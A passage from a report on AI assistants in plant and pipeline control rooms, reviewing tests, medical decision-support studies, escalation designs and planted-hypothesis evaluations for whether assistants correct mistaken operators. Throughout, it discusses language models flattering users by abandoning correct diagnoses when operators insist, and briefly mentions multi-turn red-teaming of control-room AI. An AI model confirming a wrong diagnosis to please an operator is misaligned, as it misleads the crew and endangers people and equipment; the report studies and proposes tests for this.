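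The ranking was fairly good without an operator's influence. In 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, the fixed rules ranked a true fault first in 14, GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. All three methods always included a true fault in their top three. Most mistakes involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a pressure sensor that reads wrongly, so the operator's wording matters. In a scenario with a single fault, at least two of the top three explanations are wrong, but an assistant asked a question like "Could it be the sensor?" could reasonably call any of them possible. The operator would learn more by asking it to rank the explanations.

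Vyas and Mercangöz then compared five ways of checking the proposed commands. The first carried out any command the plant's controls could accept. The second had the same language model review the proposal, and the third simulated its effects for 30 minutes. The fourth compared the proposal with fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure, and the fifth combined those rules with a simulation. Without any AI, the plant shut down in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

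| Model | No validation | Review by the same model | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

*Plant shutdowns in 20 scenarios.*

Each number comes from one run of each scenario, so a difference of one or two shutdowns may be chance. The models are also small and far less capable than the best available in late 2026. Still, a second opinion from the same model produced no clear benefit. The reviewing model received the first diagnosis and had to judge whether the commands addressed the suspected fault, so it could approve a sensible response to a fault the plant did not have.

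The fixed rules were more cautious about diagnoses. They required evidence from a trusted record of measurements and alarms and did not count a language model's own diagnosis as evidence. A developer could apply the same rule to an operator's diagnosis.

More information did not reliably correct the models' mistakes. In a smaller test on six difficult scenarios, Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini extra details about the plant. In several trials, without any encouragement from an operator, both models kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a drum that was already draining, even though their input included the drum's level.

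The test also lacked time pressure, because the researchers paused the simulated plant while the models worked. In one scenario, a pump failure shuts the plant down in just under seven minutes. Qwen3 8B with rules and simulation averaged 398 seconds per decision, or more than six and a half minutes. In a real plant, the crew might have to act on its own diagnosis before the assistant replied.

### Tests of what models know about power grids

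Other researchers have tested language models on written questions about electricity. EPRI published the best-known results on 9 December 2025. According to Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs*, 94 experts wrote more than 2,100 questions and answers covering 35 areas of power engineering. EPRI ran each model three times to measure how much its scores varied.

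Models did better on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reported that GPT-5 answered 63% of the hardest open-ended questions correctly, while models from Google, Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI scored between 46% and 59%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores reflect AI from a year ago. EPRI adds newer models to *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* as it evaluates them.

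Two benchmarks from late 2026 test more than recall. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has 300 questions that require an AI agent to find and combine different kinds of grid data within limits on time and software use. *PS-HalluBench* (2026) has 200 handwritten questions designed to provoke hallucinations, with answers that its developers checked using calculations and network diagrams. It may be the more relevant of the two, because a common way to provoke a hallucination is to ask a question with a false assumption, and operators' questions often contain one.

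None of these benchmarks measures whether an assistant defers to a mistaken operator. Better knowledge should reduce an assistant's own mistakes, but Ping and colleagues found that a model that has the right answer can still abandon it when a user objects.

### Did any evaluation include a mistaken operator?

| System or benchmark | Stage | What the evaluation measured | Did it include a mistaken operator? |
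|---|---|---|---|
| AI Genie | In production | Time to review outage requests | None reported |
| GridCompanion | Field trials | No scores reported | None reported |
| aLLarMa | Public demonstration | No scores reported | None reported |
| eGridGPT | Prototype | Matching equipment names, and one simulated event | No |
| Texas A&M assistant | Prototype | One forecast, and some impossible readings | No |
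| NuHF-Claw | Prototype | One event, task times and workload | No |
| OperAItor | Prototype | Fault ranking in 20 scenarios, and shutdowns in 500 runs | No, it had no operator giving a diagnosis |
| EPRI benchmark | Test of general models | More than 2,100 questions | No, it tested knowledge |
| PowerBench | Test of AI agents | 300 data-analysis questions | Not a stated aim |
| PS-HalluBench | Test of general models | 200 questions | Not a stated aim |

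None of these evaluations reports how often an assistant confirms a wrong diagnosis or disputes a correct one, though companies may have run such tests privately. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), another proposal for grid control rooms, cites NRT-Bench, a benchmark for multi-turn red-teaming of AI operators in safety-critical control rooms. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Doing this over several turns resembles the pressure from an operator who keeps insisting on a wrong diagnosis, although a mistaken operator is sincere and usually has some real evidence.

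OperAItor would be the easiest to adapt because Vyas and Mercangöz have released the simulator and know the true fault in every run. They could add a sentence such as "I think it's the pressure sensor" to the diagnosis stage and see whether the ranking changed. PNNL has experience with human factors, and *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes plans to score operators in a simulated control room on whether they draw the right conclusion and can identify the assumptions behind it. Those exercises do not yet include an AI assistant.

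### What simulation and human authority can catch

Developers give two main arguments that such assistants are safe enough to use. First, existing engineering software can check what the language model proposes. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes the model as generating candidate plans, which grid-analysis tools then verify. Second, a person makes the final decision. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, promise that operators at CAISO will still make that decision and that the AI will only advise.

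Simulation can catch dangerous actions, as one OperAItor scenario shows. Liquid was leaking from a drum below the distillation column's condenser, and GPT-5 nano responded by lowering the drum's target liquid level. The control system then drew out more liquid, and the plant shut down after about 23 minutes. Without AI, the plant would have run for about 46 minutes. When the software simulated the proposals first, it chose to slow production instead, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

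But the simulation in OperAItor was an exact copy of the plant, including the leak. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that this gave it information a real digital twin would lack. If the twin had modeled a sound drum with a faulty level sensor, lowering the target would probably have looked harmless, since the simulated drum would have settled at the new level. That prediction would have been correct for a plant in that condition, but the actual drum was leaking.

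The same thing can happen in the invented pipeline example. An operator who believes the line is slack asks the assistant to simulate further pumping. With a vapour pocket of 50 cubic metres and no leak, the simulation shows the line filling in half an hour, and the assistant reports that the plan is sound. The operator now has a detailed forecast that supports the wrong diagnosis and may be more persuasive than the assistant's opinion alone.

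The assistant can use simulation to test the diagnosis by running it for both explanations and comparing the results with later readings. After 40 minutes, the slack-line simulation predicts that as much oil leaves the pipe as enters it, while the leak simulation still predicts a gap of 100 cubic metres an hour. The flow meters can then show which explanation fits better. Grid operators already use a similar method called state estimation, which combines many measurements and can reveal one that is inconsistent with the rest, but only if the other measurements are good enough and the model correctly shows which equipment is switched on.

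Even when a simulation correctly shows a mismatch, people may not be persuaded, as happened at Marshall. Simulation helps most when its users have agreed beforehand what result would change their minds.

The argument from human authority has a similar weakness. Giving the operator the final say works well when the assistant proposes something foolish and the operator understands the situation. It also protects against a misled assistant acting by itself. In a case of false confirmation, though, the operator made the original mistake, and the assistant has just given them a reason to be more confident in it. Many of the AutoCAMS students followed a wrong diagnosis even though they were free to reject it.

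At the panel Khuhro describes, someone asked how developers test for critical events that a model misses, and part of the answer was that humans provide a second line of defence. That is reasonable if the human has looked at the evidence separately, but an operator who asks an assistant to check a diagnosis usually hopes the assistant will be the second line.

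## How an assistant should disagree

An assistant can serve as a second line of defence only if it sometimes tells operators that they are wrong and they act on the warning. Its developers have to decide when it forms its own diagnosis, what it shows the operator, how sure it must be before it objects, and who makes the final decision if the disagreement persists. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from medicine and from online experiments with laypeople. The evidence covers each choice separately, and none of it comes from a control room.

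### Diagnosing before hearing the operator's view

The simplest protection against deference is to have the assistant diagnose the fault from plant data before it receives the operator's hypothesis. Telling it to ignore the hypothesis is much weaker, as Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found in their transcripts for *From Tool to Teammate*. They gave 70 US physicians a customised version of GPT-4, now long out of date, to help with written cases. One group consulted the AI from the start. The other first wrote down three possible diagnoses, then pasted them in with the case. The researchers instructed the model to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answers.

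The AI was much more likely to include all three of a physician's diagnoses in its own list of five if it had seen them first. In a sample of 58 cases, it did so 48% of the time. When it had not seen them, its list included all three diagnoses that a physician had given for the same case only 3% of the time. Including a diagnosis in the list was not the same as endorsing it, but if three of the five places go to the physician's ideas, there is less room for the one the physician missed.

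Developers can avoid this by giving the assistant only the operator's observations at first, much as the mining-truck system did for most of its analysts. The operator could answer "What have you seen or been told?" and "What do you think it is?" in separate fields of a form, and the assistant would receive only the first answer. The observations will still reveal some of the operator's hypothesis. If the pumps speed up after a low-pressure alarm, the assistant could infer that the operator suspects a slack line, and developers can't hide the pump speed because the diagnosis depends on it.

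Once the software has stored the independent diagnosis, the assistant can read the operator's hypothesis and reasons and revise its estimate. The screen should show both figures, for example "leak 70% before your message, 40% after, because of the recalibration". The operator can then judge whether the recalibration deserves that much weight. (It may be better to keep the first figure out of the model's second prompt, since the models in Kim's chemical-plant test clung to wrong answers when they saw their own earlier diagnosis.)

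Developers also have to decide whether the operator should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the assistant's. *Sycophancy*, a page on a personal wiki that discusses AI in nuclear plants, recommends that operators consult the AI before they state a conclusion. That would prevent the assistant from deferring to the operator, but operators would then receive a machine's diagnosis before they had one of their own, as the AutoCAMS students did.

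In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

| | AI's answers shown immediately | Radiologist answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
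| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a colleague's opinion on a finding the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

*The accuracy figures cover the findings on which radiologists were expected to agree most.*

Committing to an answer first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They revised only about 5% of the answers the AI disagreed with, and they were less inclined to ask a colleague about a disagreement. The sample was small and most of the differences are within the margin of error. Still, the pattern is a problem for anyone trying to correct a mistaken operator, who has already settled on an answer.

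The physicians in the GPT-4 trial were more willing to change their answers. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%. Those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the same items. But the AI alone scored at least as well as either group did with its help, so agreeing with it tended to improve a physician's score.

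Control room operators usually have a first explanation within seconds and will not wait for software. The assistant can work in parallel and show its diagnosis once the operator has entered theirs. It should show an urgent diagnosis, such as a probable leak, immediately, because withholding it for two minutes to protect the operator's independence would be hard to defend afterwards.

### A verdict, the evidence or a check

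Suppose the assistant concludes that the invented pipeline is leaking, but the operator thinks it is slack. The assistant could say "I disagree, this is a leak", list the evidence for and against each explanation, or propose a check that would distinguish a leak from slack.

If the assistant says only that the diagnosis is wrong, the operator can read the message quickly but can't tell whether it is based on an accurate instrument reading or a faulty one. The operator may then dismiss it, just as FirstEnergy's operators dismissed calls from neighbouring utilities.

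Medical researchers were already working on fuller objections in 1983. Everett and colleagues cite two programs from that year that critiqued a physician's own plan. A critiquing system can concentrate on the points where it would act differently, but it starts from the user's plan. If it accepts the diagnosis behind that plan, it may only check whether the operator is filling the slack line correctly. It therefore needs an independent diagnosis to compare the plan with.

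In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed that decision software should stop recommending answers. It should instead help people explore the hypotheses they are considering by supplying evidence for and against each one. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put a number on that evidence. The weight that a reading *x* gives to a hypothesis *h* is:

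weight = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither. The low reading that set off the pipeline alarm has a weight of about zero, because every explanation predicts it. Suppose a flow gap that persists for 40 minutes has a 90% chance of occurring if there is a leak and a 10% chance otherwise. The gap is then 9 times as likely with a leak as without one, so its weight is positive and the operator should focus on it.

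Le and colleagues tested the idea on 302 laypeople, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong on half of the houses. On those, people who saw its recommendation and the evidence for it chose the same wrong answer 74% of the time. People who saw the evidence for all three prices but no recommendation did so 53% of the time. This second group also chose a different answer from the model slightly more often when it was right (24% against 18%), and took no longer to decide. But the evidence for one house pointed strongly to the wrong price, and everyone who saw it in a follow-up study chose that price.

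In a second experiment, described in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 people in Germany estimated whether strangers earned more than the median income. Those who could click to see the evidence on each side did no better than people without any AI, and took about 52 seconds per case instead of 41. Only 63% of them opened the evidence every time. An operator who is sure of a diagnosis has even less reason to click, so an assistant should display its strongest case against the diagnosis without being asked.

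Material that helps people verify a diagnosis may not help them reject it. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, gave 69 physicians an AI's diagnosis of chest X-rays, sometimes with four confirmed examples for comparison, all showing the disease the AI had named. When the AI was right, physicians were slightly more accurate with the examples (69% against 64%). When it was wrong, they were right 27% of the time with or without them. With no AI at all, they were right on only 24% of those X-rays, so the cases were hard and the AI may not have misled anyone. In the pipeline case, the equivalent of these examples would be showing the operator four earlier slack-line restarts, all of which might look much like a leak.

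A discriminating check avoids this because it tests the competing explanations against each other. The operator doesn't have to accept that the assistant is right, only that the reading would settle the matter. The assistant should state what each explanation predicts before anyone takes the reading, for example "If the line is slack, the gap should close by 04:40". Otherwise the operator can double the estimated size of the vapour pocket afterwards to fit the result.

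No experiment has compared proposing a check with giving a verdict or listing evidence, so the case for proposing a check rests mainly on this reasoning. The approach is also limited because some faults have no quick check, the assistant may propose an uninformative check, and some checks are risky, such as closing a valve on a pressurized line.

Another possibility is to have the assistant argue against every diagnosis. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research on this devil's advocate role. People assigned to it often argue unconvincingly because they don't believe what they are saying. The paper also cites an experiment in which a language model in the role improved group decisions under some conditions. In a control room, however, an assistant that objects to every diagnosis gives no evidence that a particular one is wrong, so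 operators would soon learn to ignore its objections. Asking "what would you expect to see next if this is slack?" is useful whether or not the assistant has doubts.

### How sure the assistant must be

Operators are usually right, so most objections from even a good assistant can be mistaken. Suppose operators are wrong in 5% of diagnoses, and the assistant objects to 90% of wrong diagnoses and 10% of right ones. In 1,000 diagnoses, it makes 45 justified objections (90% of 50) and 95 mistaken ones (10% of 950), so only 32% of its objections are justified. If operators were wrong in 20% of diagnoses, 69% would be justified.

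Whether the crew should respond to an objection that is probably mistaken depends on what the response costs. Let P be the probability that the operator is wrong. Let B be the loss that the response avoids if the operator is wrong, and C its cost if the operator is right. The expected gain from responding is:

P × B − (1 − P) × C

This is above zero when:

P > C / (B + C)

Suppose B is 50, in whatever units the company uses. A check that costs 1 is worthwhile when P exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A shutdown that costs 20 is worthwhile when P exceeds 20/70, or about 29%. An objection that is right 32% of the time therefore easily justifies the check but only narrowly justifies the shutdown.

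When both responses pass their thresholds, the crew should choose the one with the larger expected gain. A check takes time, so suppose that waiting for the result reduces the avoidable loss from 50 to 40. Closing the line immediately is then better only if P is above 66%. If waiting would reduce the avoidable loss to 10, because oil is escaping faster, the figure drops to 32%. An assistant should therefore grade its response:

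| Probability that the operator is wrong | Response, if waiting costs 10 |
|---|---|
| Below about 2% | Stay quiet |
| About 2% to 66% | Propose a check |
| Above 66% | Recommend closing the line now |

The same rule applies when the assistant agrees. An operator with a 5% error rate and no assistant should make the quick check every time, because 5% is above the 2% threshold. If an assistant that never defers agrees with the diagnosis, the risk of error falls to 0.6% and the crew can skip the check. Over 1,000 diagnoses, this avoids 855 unnecessary checks but misses 5 errors, which together do as much harm as 250 unnecessary checks.

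If the assistant defers half the time, the operator is still wrong in 3% of the cases where the assistant agrees, so the crew should keep checking. A crew that stopped would save about 900 on checks but lose nearly 1,400 on the 27 or 28 errors it missed, leaving it worse off than if it had no assistant.

These calculations require a reliable probability, which a language model may not supply. They also leave out an important risk, that a mistaken objection will make the crew ignore a justified one later.

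### What mistaken objections do to trust

Clinics in Nairobi provide some of the best field evidence on graded objections. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that ran GPT-4o in the background while clinicians typed their notes. It showed a green tick if it found no problems, a yellow bell that clinicians could open or ignore, or a red pop-up that they had to acknowledge. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits handled by 106 clinicians, about half of whom were randomly assigned the tool.

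Finding the right threshold for red alerts took a lot of work. In early tests, they appeared whenever a patient's history was incomplete by textbook standards. Acting on them all would have required the clinics to drastically change how they kept records, so the developers relaxed the rule. In another version, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another.

Even after these repairs, clinicians initially ignored many alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same share as among clinicians who could not see the alerts. The clinics then made the tool faster, coached staff and showed clinicians how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with the tool. The result reflects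 the coaching as well as the software. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

The reviewers' ratings also show how much the colours meant.

| Last colour shown | Diagnosis contained an error | Choice of tests contained an error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 31% |

The reviewers accepted more than half of the diagnoses left in red, although clinicians may have had good reasons to override those alerts, and the reviewers often disagreed with each other. The colours still carried information about diagnoses, but almost none about the choice of tests. This is a concern for an assistant whose main job is to propose checks, because it may be better at noticing a doubtful diagnosis than at saying how to test it.

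The developers added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether the red pop-up would appear. But a tick amounts to agreement with the diagnosis, and about a fifth of the diagnoses that received one contained an error. A control-room display could instead list what the assistant compared, such as "flow balance and both pressure transmitters: no conflict with slack line".

Better decisions do not guarantee better outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of language-model assistance with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. According to the medical news outlet ReachMD, treatment planning improved with the tool, but treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with it and 2.0% without it. Failures were rare in both groups, so a small benefit would be hard to detect.

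People also act on some mistaken objections. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that a language-model tool in Kenyan clinics gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians followed them fully or partly in 59% of those cases, though follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Similarly, a plant operator might correctly close a valve to stop a leak, then reopen it because the assistant wrongly suggests that the sensor is faulty.

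An assistant that objects less often can help a crew correct more errors if the crew takes its objections more seriously. Suppose the crew acts on 40% of the objections from the assistant described above, and so corrects 18 of the 50 errors. A second assistant objects to only 60% of wrong diagnoses and 2% of right ones, which gives 30 justified objections and 19 mistaken ones. If the crew acts on 80% of each kind, it corrects 24 errors. The two response rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. Some loss of trust may also be useful, since the AutoCAMS students who had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis checked its later ones more carefully.

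### Who settles the disagreement

In most proposed systems, the operator hears the assistant's objection and then decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice.

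The comparison used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The researchers attribute the gap to what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
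| First person, after seeing the AI's advice, ended up with the right answer | 34% | 80% |
| Independent second person chose the right answer | 71% | 47% |

People who received correct advice that contradicted their own view adopted it only about a third of the time. An independent second person sided with the AI twice as often. The second person had no earlier answer to defend, which fits the claim that a fresh view helps break a fixation.

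When the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 percentage points worse than ordinary advice. The AI and the second person tended to find the same cases difficult, so they often shared a mistake that the first person had avoided. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. Explaining the AI's advice sometimes narrowed the gap, but the tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice. It did worse in three, all from a task where people working alone were barely better than chance.

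The tree's more serious weakness for control rooms is that, like Kempt and Nagel's rule for doctors, it accepts any diagnosis on which the operator and the AI agree, even a wrong one. It also depends on the AI judging independently, so a sycophantic assistant that heard the operator's diagnosis first would rarely trigger a second opinion.

The earlier numbers show how much depends on the second person. In 1,000 diagnoses with 50 operator errors, the assistant objects 140 times and wrongly agrees 5 times. With only two possible explanations, the errors that remain are:

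| Who settles the 140 disagreements | Errors left |
|---|---|
| Nobody, because there is no assistant | 50 |
| The operator, responding to advice as in Berger and colleagues | 54 |
| A second person, judging as in Berger and colleagues | 68 |
| A second person who is right 95% of the time in these cases | 12 |
| A check that is right 95% of the time in these cases | 12 |

The second and third rows show that an assistant less accurate than the operators can make matters worse, even with a tie-breaker. They are not forecasts, because people found most of the tasks in those datasets much harder than operators seem to find routine faults. The results in the last two rows depend on a person or reading that is reliable in exactly the cases where the operator and assistant disagree. A second person who relies on the same faulty meter would not qualify. Even then, five errors remain, and a crew can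 find them only by also checking some of the cases where the operator and assistant agree.

Berger and colleagues also built their tie-breaks by recombining old answers, so nobody in the data was called over to settle a disagreement. A real shift lead would know who was asking, and might hear "the system thinks it's a leak, but I've told it it's slack" before looking at the readings. The shift lead should see the plant data and name a diagnosis before hearing who holds which view, so that the second view is independent. The scheme needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, compared with 14% in this example. At night, getting a second person may mean telephoning an engineer at home.

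Airlines use a different model, training pilots to speak up in steps that grow firmer as the danger grows. One common version, PACE, moves from a probing question to an alert, a direct challenge and finally an emergency warning. If the pilot flying does not respond, the other pilot may take control. An assistant on the invented pipeline could follow similar steps, short of taking control.

| Step | Trigger | Message |
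|---|---|---|
| Question | The operator's diagnosis is doubtful | "If the line is slack, when should the flow gap close?" |
| Alert | The predicted change does not happen | "The gap is still 100 cubic metres an hour, ten minutes after the line should have filled." |
| Challenge | A leak is likely enough to justify a shutdown | "Recommend stopping the pumps and closing the valves." |
| Escalation | No response within an agreed time | The software alerts the shift lead and shows both diagnoses. |

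Unlike an assistant, a co-pilot is a qualified colleague with a stake in the landing. A co-pilot can also take over the aircraft, whereas few companies would let an assistant take over a pipeline because it disagreed with the operator. Many language models also tend to give in when the user keeps insisting, which is the opposite of what a co-pilot is trained to do. Developers should therefore put the triggers in fixed software that reads the meters and a clock, and have the model explain them.

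### The case for a quiet assistant

An operator in the middle of an upset may have hundreds of alarms, a ringing telephone and several other lines to run. Every objection takes attention from something else, and the operator can't tell whether it is worth reading without reading it. Operators would probably mute an assistant that commented on every alarm, but the number of objections may be manageable if it comments only on diagnoses. At the rate of leak-alarm calls that Enbridge's analysts received in 2010, an assistant that objected to 14% of diagnoses would do so about once every two to five shifts.

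Objections can also unintentionally shift authority from the operator to the assistant. An operator who overrules a logged warning and turns out to be wrong will have to explain the decision to an investigator. Following a mistaken warning is easier to excuse, so the operator may start shutting down lines that are fine. The Nairobi clinics increased compliance partly by ranking clinicians on how often they left alerts unresolved, but in a control room the same ranking would turn advice into something close to an order, while the operator remained responsible for the result.

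Operators also have information that the assistant lacks. At first, AI Consult called for tests that the clinics could not perform, and it stopped only after staff gave feedback. A pipeline assistant might similarly keep requesting a reading from a transmitter that everyone on site knows is broken.

These are good reasons for a high threshold and short messages, but weaker reasons for an assistant that responds only when asked. The clinics first tried a version that clinicians opened by clicking a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. An operator who is confident in a wrong diagnosis is especially unlikely to ask. The assistant can instead diagnose every incident in the background and interrupt only when the expected gain is large.

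### A hypothetical restart decision at Marshall

Enbridge's supervisor approved a second restart in a telephone call at 6:35 a.m. on 26 July 2010. That call shows how the four choices might work together. The assistant's actions and the probabilities in this example are hypothetical.

Before the call, the assistant diagnoses the line from its pressures, flows and valve positions, using data that starts before the previous evening's shutdown. Someone has told it that the valves at Niles are closed, which is an observation, but not that the crew suspects column separation.

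The assistant starts from odds of 1 to 99 that an alarm like this means a leak. The crew cannot account for 1,330 cubic metres of oil, and the suspected gap explains only 632. Suppose this mismatch is 20 times as likely with a leak as without one. The odds become 20 to 99, a probability of 17%. Pressure at Marshall, which is on fairly flat land, also collapsed during the shutdown and never recovered. If that is five times as likely with a leak, the odds are about even. But the two signs may overlap, and if the second multiplies the odds by only 1.5, the probability of a leak is 23%.

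With the costs used earlier, keeping the line closed until someone has inspected it is worthwhile above 29%. The two estimates fall on either side of that threshold, so they lead to different decisions. Both are far above the 2% needed to justify a quick check, and Enbridge's own procedure includes a very quick one, looking up the pressure held during the shutdown.

On the call, the shift lead asks whether the leak alarm is valid. The assistant says that the leak-detection software may be unreliable with the valves at Niles closed, but that the flow meters and the Marshall pressure transmitter do not depend on that software. Without calling the alarm valid or false, it gives the two volumes and asks the crew to look up the holding pressure before restarting.

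The analyst replies that the rest of the oil went into filling and pressurising the line. Because the analyst has given a reason, the assistant tests it. Adding another 698 cubic metres to the pipe should have raised the pressure, but the pressure at Marshall is still close to zero. The crew then looks up the holding pressure, which was sufficient. If that result is ten times as likely with a leak as without one, even the lower estimate rises from 23% to 75%, and the assistant recommends keeping the line closed.

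The supervisor may still disagree and has the authority to do so. A rule agreed in advance then delays the restart until someone who has not been on the call has examined the pressure record without hearing either explanation. The operator on the next shift did roughly this later that morning and saw the collapse. An hour or two of deliveries might have been lost to the delay. The second restart sent roughly 260,000 gallons into the broken pipe, judging by the crew's figure for the first.

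Knowing an accident's cause makes it easy to choose the right readings and generous likelihoods. The same assistant would also have monitored ordinary restarts. If Enbridge's analysts correctly blamed column separation 700 to 1,800 times a year, and the assistant objected to a tenth of those diagnoses, it would have raised 70 to 180 mistaken objections a year. Looking up a stored pressure that often is a small burden, but closing the line each time would not be.

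## How to validate that an assistant will disagree

A company that buys a control-room assistant needs evidence that it will object when an operator is wrong. Vendors are more likely to offer a figure for diagnostic accuracy, which can make the worse assistant look better. Suppose operators get 5% of diagnoses wrong. An assistant that always agrees with them will be right 95% of the time. An assistant that makes its own diagnoses and is right 90% of the time scores lower, but in 1,000 incidents it objects to 45 of the 50 operator errors, while the first assistant objects to none.

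To check whether an assistant will disagree, testers need planted-hypothesis tests, in which they give the assistant or the crew a diagnosis they know is wrong and record whether anyone corrects it. Testing on more incidents does not solve the problem, because operators are right in most of them. A sample of 300 would contain only about 15 operator errors.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
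|---|---|
| False-confirmation rate | Share of wrong hypotheses that the assistant agrees with |
| Mistaken-disagreement rate | Share of right hypotheses that the assistant objects to |
| Correct diagnoses lost | Of the faults it diagnoses correctly without a hypothesis, the share it gets wrong after hearing a wrong one, minus the share it gets wrong on a plain repeat |
| Crew recovery rate | Of the crews that hold a wrong hypothesis, the share that drop it before a set deadline |
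| Time to recovery | Time from the first evidence that could expose the error to the first action that suits the true cause |

Testers should report how often the assistant confirms a wrong diagnosis together with how often it disputes a correct one, because an assistant that always objects or always agrees scores zero on one of them. An assistant can also score zero on both by never committing itself. For example, "A slack line is possible, so keep monitoring" is a fair answer ten minutes after a restart, when the readings fit several explanations, but a poor one after 40 minutes. Testers should count noncommittal answers separately and note whether the assistant also proposed a check that would tell the explanations apart.

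The share of correct diagnoses that the assistant abandons after the operator states a mistaken one helps show whether false confirmations come from deference or from the assistant's own mistakes, which call for different remedies.

The crew measures matter because an objection doesn't help if everyone ignores it. Average recovery time can mislead because it leaves out crews that never recover. If four crews in ten recover after 10 minutes with one assistant, and nine in ten recover after 18 minutes with another, the average favours the first assistant even though far fewer of its crews recover. It is better to report the share of crews that recover before a deadline, such as the time at which a tank would overflow.

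### Offline tests with planted hypotheses

The cheapest tests need only stored plant data. Testers give the assistant the same readings with the right hypothesis, a wrong one or none. They vary how sure the operator sounds (two levels), the operator's seniority (three levels) and how often the operator insists (one or three turns), which gives 12 ways to state a hypothesis. Each fault then takes 26 conversations: 12 with the right hypothesis, 12 with a wrong one and two with none. A hundred faults take 2,600 conversations, which software can run without a crew.

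The wrong hypotheses should be ones operators would hold. Testers can show several operators the first few minutes of readings from each fault, ask what they think has happened, and use the most common wrong answer in the test.

Testers should also give the assistant the readings in stages, which the published tests of language models did not do. In the invented pipeline example, the assistant can reasonably say at ten minutes that a slack line is likely. Testers would then record how long the assistant takes to withdraw that answer once the flow gap has lasted too long for a slack line to explain. Some cases should include a true report of something no instrument records, such as maintenance having drained a section.

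Suppose an assistant confirms none of 300 wrong hypotheses. Its true false-confirmation rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
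|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer for the larger samples. One false confirmation in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. A tester who allowed for one failure would need about 470 trials to keep the limit at 1%.

The calculation assumes independent trials, but 300 conversations about 30 faults in ten wordings each are not independent, because an assistant that misunderstands a fault may fail in all ten wordings. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of conversations per fault and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 conversations are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 5%. Ping and colleagues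 found that models' susceptibility varied more between questions than between models, so the correlation could well be high. It cannot be estimated from a test without failures, which is a good reason to add more faults instead of more wordings.

Even a low limit applies only to faults like those in the test. If the test did not include a drifting flow meter, the result provides little evidence about how the assistant would respond to one.

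### Replaying past accidents

Data from real accidents contain confusing combinations that a test writer might not invent. A tester could give an assistant the Marshall readings up to the 6:35 a.m. telephone call, tell it that the crew believes there is column separation, and ask whether the leak alarm is valid.

The NTSB's report on Marshall has been public since 2012, so a language model may have already learned the answer from it or from news coverage. Removing names and dates helps, but an unusual sequence of events could still identify the accident.

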